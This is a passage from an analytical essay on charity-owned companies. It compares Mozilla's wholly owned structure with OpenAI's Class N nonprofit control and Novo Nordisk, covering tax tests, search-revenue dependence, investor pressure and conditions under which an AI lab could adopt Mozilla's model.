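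Settling for a tenth of the reserve looks like a good result for Mozilla, but it gives other charities little guidance. The settlement produced no ruling on whether search payments are royalties, and Baker's announcement did not specify which issues the $1.5 million covered. If the net-income rule does explain the light tax on the licence fees, the Foundation has relied on much the same view of search income since the settlement.

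### The public support test

The review also raised the question of whether the Foundation was a public charity. The usual test adds up five years of income. Gifts and grants count as public support, but the amount counted from each donor is usually capped at 2% of total support. Total support also includes investment income, such as dividends and royalties. A charity passes if public support is at least a third of the total. If the share is between 10% and a third, the charity can still pass by showing from its facts and circumstances that it is a public body.

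Calling the search income royalties kept it from counting as unrelated business income, but royalties still count toward total support. That made it harder for the Foundation to show that a third of its support came from the public. The Register reported that the Foundation could not reach a third and relied on the 10% route in its 2007 accounts.

By 2021 the Mozilla Foundation was reporting a comfortable 76% public support over five years, or $45.9 million out of $60.0 million, but it had left nearly all the licence fees out of the total. It listed $73.5 million as receipts from related activities, which this version of the test ignores, although it called the fees "licensing royalties" elsewhere in the same return. If the Foundation had counted that money as royalties, its public support would have been about 34%, barely enough to pass.

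Dividends count toward the total support against which public support is measured. On the 2021 figures, the Foundation could have received about $78 million in dividends over the five years before its public support fell below a third of the total. The unusual investment income of 2022 and 2023 must have used up most of that margin. From 2020 to 2024 the Foundation received $42.9 million in gifts and grants and $66.3 million in investment income, which puts public support at 39% at most. The discount for large donors removed a sixth of the gifts in the 2021 calculation, and a similar discount for 2020 to 2024 would have brought the share to about a third.

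Any dividends since June 2026 go to Mozilla.org, the new shareholder, and do not count in the Foundation's calculation. Mozilla.org may not need to pass the test. The Foundation appoints most of its board, so Mozilla.org resembles what the tax return calls a Type I supporting organisation, which counts as a public charity through its tie to another public charity. If Mozilla.org qualifies on that basis, it can receive dividends of any size, but its status depends on the Foundation's.

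### Limits on owning a business

A charity that fails these tests becomes a private foundation. In its 2006 accounts, the Mozilla Foundation mentioned only one consequence, a 2% tax on net investment income, and the following year's estimate was about $100,000. The Foundation did not mention the limit on business holdings, which could have ended the structure.

Under section 4943 of the tax code, a private foundation and its insiders, such as major donors and directors, may together generally own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The penalty starts at 10% of the value of the excess and can rise to 200%, so in practice a foundation has to sell. As a private foundation, the Foundation would have had to sell 80% of a company it had promised never to sell, unless an exception applied. It could have argued that the company's business was functionally related to its charitable purpose,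 or that the company got at least 95% of its income from passive sources such as royalties. Both arguments would have raised the same questions the IRS was already asking about search income.

Congress added another exception in 2018, with the food company Newman's Own in mind. The foundation must own all of the company's voting stock and must not have bought it. The company must give the foundation all of its net operating income within 120 days of the end of each year, apart from a reasonable reserve for the business. Donors and their families may not help run the company, and most of the foundation's directors must come from outside the company's board and management.

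Mozilla might have met the ownership condition until June 2026, but it would have had trouble with the payout. *Investing in a rebel alliance* (2025), published by Mozilla, put the group's reserves at about $1.4 billion, while the Foundation's net assets were $117.5 million at the end of 2024, so most of the money had stayed in the companies. An AI lab that wanted to reinvest its profits in computing power would have the same difficulty on a larger scale.

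The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the OpenAI Foundation, which held about 26% of OpenAI Group after the October 2025 restructuring, is a public charity despite its name. It is therefore exempt from both the limit on business holdings and the rule that private foundations pay out about 5% of their assets a year. If it lost that status, the 2018 exception would not help, because the foundation owns only part of the company. It would have to sell about $30 billion of stock to get from 26% to 20%, based on the Chronicle's January 2026 valuation of its stake at $130 billion, and more if insiders held voting shares. Its special rights over the board might also count against it, because the limit concerns votes. The required payout would be around $6.5 billion a year, compared with the $7.5 million in grants that OpenAI's nonprofit made in 2024.

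Those special rights also complicate the licence-fee route. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is well below the threshold for taxing fees from a controlled company, but the threshold applies to votes or value, whichever is higher. The stronger the foundation's legal power to elect the board, the harder it would be to argue that a fee from OpenAI Group should be tax-free.

For a charity in this position, selling shares is the safest way to raise cash. The gain is normally free of unrelated business income tax, and neither the gain nor any rise in the value of shares the charity keeps counts in the public support test. A $1 billion dividend is also free of that tax, but the charity would then need about $500 million in qualifying public support over the same five years to stay at the test's one-third threshold. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition of nonprofits already wants the OpenAI Foundation to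 diversify in case AI valuations fall. Each sale would help it diversify but would also shrink its stake in the company it is supposed to control.

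## Testing the model against an AI lab's costs and investors

Mozilla has never sold shares in the Corporation to raise money. Search companies paid for almost everything instead, which kept investors out but left the group dependent on one customer.

### Living on one customer

Google pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. In 2006 it supplied more than 85% of Mozilla's revenue, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla 2006 Financial FAQ*. In 2024 a single customer, almost certainly Google, supplied 86% of Mozilla's contract revenue. The proportion had barely changed, although Mozilla had worked on a phone operating system, subscriptions and advertising in between.

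In the same FAQ, Mozilla said that it did not vet its plans with Google and that it had spent months making this separation clear to Google and Yahoo before signing with either. It also called its cash reserve insurance against losing income. That insurance has since grown, with the group's net assets reaching $1.41 billion at the end of 2024, nearly three times that year's royalties. Mozilla has also changed partners, moving its default US search engine to Yahoo in 2014 and back to Google in 2017. But it can switch only while Google has rivals willing to pay.

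An antitrust case now threatens Google's payments to Mozilla. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. He later refused to ban its payments for default placement, which total more than $26 billion a year across all partners, because a ban might harm partners such as Mozilla. In late July 2026 the Justice Department asked the federal appeals court in Washington to overturn that refusal and send the question back to Mehta. The department argued that restoring competition should take priority over avoiding side effects on other markets (Belfiore, 2026, *La justice américaine pourrait enfoncer un clou de plus dans le cercueil*).

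Mozilla told the court in August that losing Google's money could force it to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). A browser engine is software that turns a page's code into what users see, and few independent ones remain. The revenue figures make the warning believable, although Mozilla had a strong incentive to describe the danger in strong terms.

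MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reported in October that Google wants the appeals court to throw out the monopoly finding. That would remove the basis for any ban. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, so the appeal was still open in early December 2026. A government victory would not stop the payments at once, because Mehta would have to reconsider them first.

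This is awkward for Mozilla, a charity that exists to keep the web open, because it is asking a court to preserve payments from a company found to have monopolised search. It is doing so without pressure from any shareholder. Owning all of a company protects a charity from investors, but not from the company's dependence on a major customer. An AI lab that relied on one cloud provider for both sales and computing power would have the same problem, perhaps a worse one, since the provider could also cut off the computing.

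The charity shares the exposure, because its 2023 royalties from Mozilla's companies were more than twice the $7.8 million Mozilla reported receiving in donations and grants.

### Paying staff without shares

The Corporation promised in 2005 never to grant stock, so it has to use cash to retain employees. When Mozilla bought Anonym, an advertising technology company, in 2024, it held back $44.4 million in cash for employee retention, about 3% of the whole group's net assets. A company that could grant stock could have offered that instead, which would have reduced its owners' share of any future gain but used no cash.

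The sums are much larger at an AI lab. One OpenAI executive agreed in court that he had held equity worth more than $10 million. Giving 500 people $10 million each in cash would cost a lab $5 billion, about three and a half times everything Mozilla has.

A wholly owned lab could offer "phantom" shares, which are promises to pay cash as if the employee held stock. The charity would keep every vote, but the bill would grow with the lab's value, and the lab could not sell real shares to pay it. Phantom shares would also give staff a financial reason to resist a board that wanted to slow the company down, a problem Mozilla avoids with its rule against stock. Some researchers would accept lower pay for a mission they believed in, but it is hard to know whether enough would do so to staff a leading lab, even given Mozilla's experience with browser engineers.

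### The difference in scale

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, or about $118 million a day, The Next Web reported in November. Mozilla's entire net assets would have covered that loss for 12 days, and its royalties for all of 2024 equaled less than five days of OpenAI's revenue. The comparison is rough because net assets are not all cash and an adjusted loss leaves out some costs, but no reasonable correction would bring Mozilla's finances close to OpenAI's scale.

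The timing of the money matters as much as the amount. The Foundation had a popular browser and search income before it created the Corporation, so the new company could cover its costs from the start. OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing before it had much to sell. Borrowing would have left the votes with the charity, but lenders want to see income that can repay them, and a lab in that position has little. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the analyst Nate Elliott, who saw few other places for OpenAI to find "the enormous capital required to support its costs".

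A lab with modest costs could still use the Mozilla model, but a lab that intends to match OpenAI's spending could use it only if someone were willing to donate tens of billions of dollars a year.

### How investors changed OpenAI

OpenAI first tried to raise investment under nonprofit control in 2019, through a capped-profit subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, and the nonprofit kept control and was entitled to everything above the caps. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onwards and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of profits, according to The Decoder.

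In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion, and reportedly gained the right to ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In December OpenAI announced a plan for a public benefit corporation to run the business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Reports in January 2025 put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain estimated to be 9% to 19% of the company.

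The attorneys general of Delaware and California were an obstacle because they supervise charities' assets. Delaware's Kathy Jennings had opened a review on 9 October 2024. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's Rob Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

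OpenAI's reversal preserved the nonprofit's control but not the profit caps, and investors still made their money conditional on the restructuring. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that SoftBank's approval of $22.5 billion depended on the restructuring being completed. Investors could exert this pressure without board seats, just by withholding their next payment.

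Before OpenAI removed its profit caps in October 2025, the nonprofit had a small ordinary stake, about 2% according to 2023 reporting, and a right to all profits above the caps. Since then it has had a 26% stake and no right to the excess. The nonprofit is probably much better off under the new terms if OpenAI does fairly well, but if OpenAI makes the extraordinary profits that the caps were designed for, the nonprofit will get about a quarter of each additional dollar when it might once have had all of it.

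OpenAI also gave the nonprofit a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. From the closing valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would make the company worth roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Not For Private Gain objected that the warrant rewards speed when caution might serve the public better. The objection has some force, though ordinary shares create a similar incentive.

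### Control with a minority stake

A company can separate the right to profits from the right to choose directors. OpenAI Group did this by issuing the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The ordinary shares carry the financial stakes: 26% for the foundation at closing, roughly 27% for Microsoft and 47% for employees and other investors. If the company sells more ordinary shares, the foundation's financial stake is diluted, but it keeps its right to appoint directors.

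The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on 27 October 2025 protects the arrangement by requiring the company to get the foundation's written approval before it changes its stated mission, sells itself or its main assets, issues more Class N stock or weakens that stock's rights. The company also needs approval to create most other stock that can vote on directors, except Class B shares issued in acquisitions.

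The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Mozilla Foundation never had a comparable power over Firefox. On paper, the OpenAI Foundation has more useful control over its company's products, even though it owns only a quarter of the company's shares and the Mozilla Foundation owns all of Mozilla Corporation's.

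Other shareholders can resist the foundation in one way, by voting to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, removal takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If votes matched shareholdings at closing, removing a director against the foundation's wishes would have required the support of 90% of the shares it didn't hold, which was impossible without Microsoft. The foundation would then choose the replacement. But removals become easier as the foundation's stake shrinks, and a director who expects to be removed may become more careful about upsetting investors.

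The foundation can also give up the Class N stock voluntarily. It must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or to a reduction in its rights. The memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent, although the attorney general could still go to court under charity law. The foundation's ability to give up the stock is probably the weakest point in the structure, because almost all its directors also sit on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days, which somewhat supports Weissman's view.

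The OpenAI foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The New York Times found these figures in a tax filing, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes its report. The foundation's 26% stake is the figure at closing, and any new shares reduce it unless the foundation receives some of them.

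OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. It was then valued at $852 billion and had not decided when to list. The Musk verdict in May had removed one obstacle to a listing but had not tested the structure of nonprofit control. A listing would not by itself end the Class N rights, but it would bring in many shareholders who bought for financial reasons, and the daily share price would reflect investors' reactions to any decision to delay a product.

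### What the company's directors must put first

Critics of the December 2024 plan also objected to the legal duties OpenAI's directors would have. A charity's directors must serve its mission. In Delaware, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. The law does not rank them. Courts will generally uphold an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest unless no sensible person would approve it. A board could therefore release a profitable product that did some harm to the mission and still comply with its duty.

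Enforcement is also weak. The public cannot sue over a failure to balance, and shareholders in an unlisted company can sue only if they together own at least 2% of the shares, which was about $17 billion worth at OpenAI's June 2026 valuation. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. In both cases the plaintiffs are investors, who are more likely to object to too much charity than to too little.

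OpenAI rejected the critics' account, telling Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles. In a later statement, OpenAI argued that the nonprofit would keep its authority and gain a stake worth more than $100 billion, while the company could raise the capital its mission required. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), added in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company's success would pay for the foundation's philanthropy and that both had the same mission.

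That is a good answer to the fear that the charity would end up poor and powerless. It is a weaker answer to the concern about directors' duties, because the company can share the charity's mission and still be allowed to trade it off against profit. The attorneys general evidently saw this gap, since their terms require the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain called this a critical requirement but regretted that it did not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying. The critics' concern about directors' duties still applies to decisions outside safety and security.

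Mozilla's structure mostly avoids the conflict between investors' returns and the company's purpose, because a charity is the only shareholder and the directors have no outside investors to consider. If a lab were wholly owned in the same way, the choice between registering as a public benefit corporation and as an ordinary company would matter much less than it does at OpenAI.

### Novo Nordisk as a middle case

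The Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can keep control of a listed company. Through a holding company, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the capital and 77% of the votes. Each of its unlisted A shares carries ten times as many votes as a B share, which the public can buy, and the foundation's rules bar it from selling the A shares.

If A shares have ten times the voting power of B shares and make up 24% of the capital, they carry about 76% of the votes, and the foundation also owns some B shares. At that ratio, the foundation could keep a majority until its A shares fell to one eleventh of the capital, about 9%, so a lab with this structure could sell a great deal of stock before its charity lost its voting majority.

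| | Mozilla Corporation, 2005 to June 2026 | Novo Nordisk | OpenAI Group, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's share of the capital | 100% | About 28% | 26% at closing |
| Basis of control | All the shares | Ten votes per A share | Class N stock that appoints the board |
| Outside shareholders | None | Public investors | Microsoft, staff and other investors |
| Could outsiders remove a director alone? | No | No | Yes, within limits |

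The Novo Nordisk Foundation has also used its votes to change the company's board. In October 2025, after disagreeing with the foundation over how many board members to replace, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors agreed to leave. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates in November, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation, also became chair of the company. Unlike OpenAI's board in 2023, the foundation made a leadership change that lasted.

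But the dispute was about how quickly to revive a business that was losing ground in obesity drugs. Investors had been unhappy about the same thing. The episode shows that a foundation with 28% of the capital can replace a board, but not whether it would do so to make the company earn less. It also weakened the separation between the two boards that makes Novo Nordisk attractive to OpenAI's critics.

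Two other differences limit the comparison with Novo Nordisk. The company has been profitable for decades, so it does not depend on investors who could threaten to withhold the next funding round. A US private foundation could not normally hold 77% of a company's votes, so an American equivalent would need to be a public charity or qualify for an exception.

### When Mozilla's form could suit an AI lab

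A lab that met the following conditions would probably be a specialised developer or a safety-testing company, and much smaller than OpenAI.

1. **It can pay its way early.** Sales, gifts and affordable loans cover its costs from the start or soon after. Donors who are supposed to fill a gap have committed the money in writing.
2. **It can fulfil its mission without training the largest models.** If the whole point is to compete at the frontier, the charity will need outside shareholders and should plan for them.
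3. **It could survive the loss of its biggest customer or computing supplier.** The reserve should last long enough to find another one, or to shrink in an orderly way.
4. **Enough good people will work for cash.** The lab should find this out by hiring before it promises never to issue stock.
5. **The charity can receive the profits without endangering its public-charity status.** The founders should run the figures for a very good year as well as an ordinary one.
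6. **The charity cannot sell control on its own.** A sale of shares needs the consent of someone outside both boards, such as a state attorney general.
7. **The charity can stop a dangerous release.** It has a written veto and its own technical staff, who can judge a model without relying on the company's managers.
8. **The founders have decided what happens if the money runs out.** They might close the lab, merge it with another charity or sell shares without votes. They should choose before an investor is offering terms, because by then the lab may be too short of cash to refuse.
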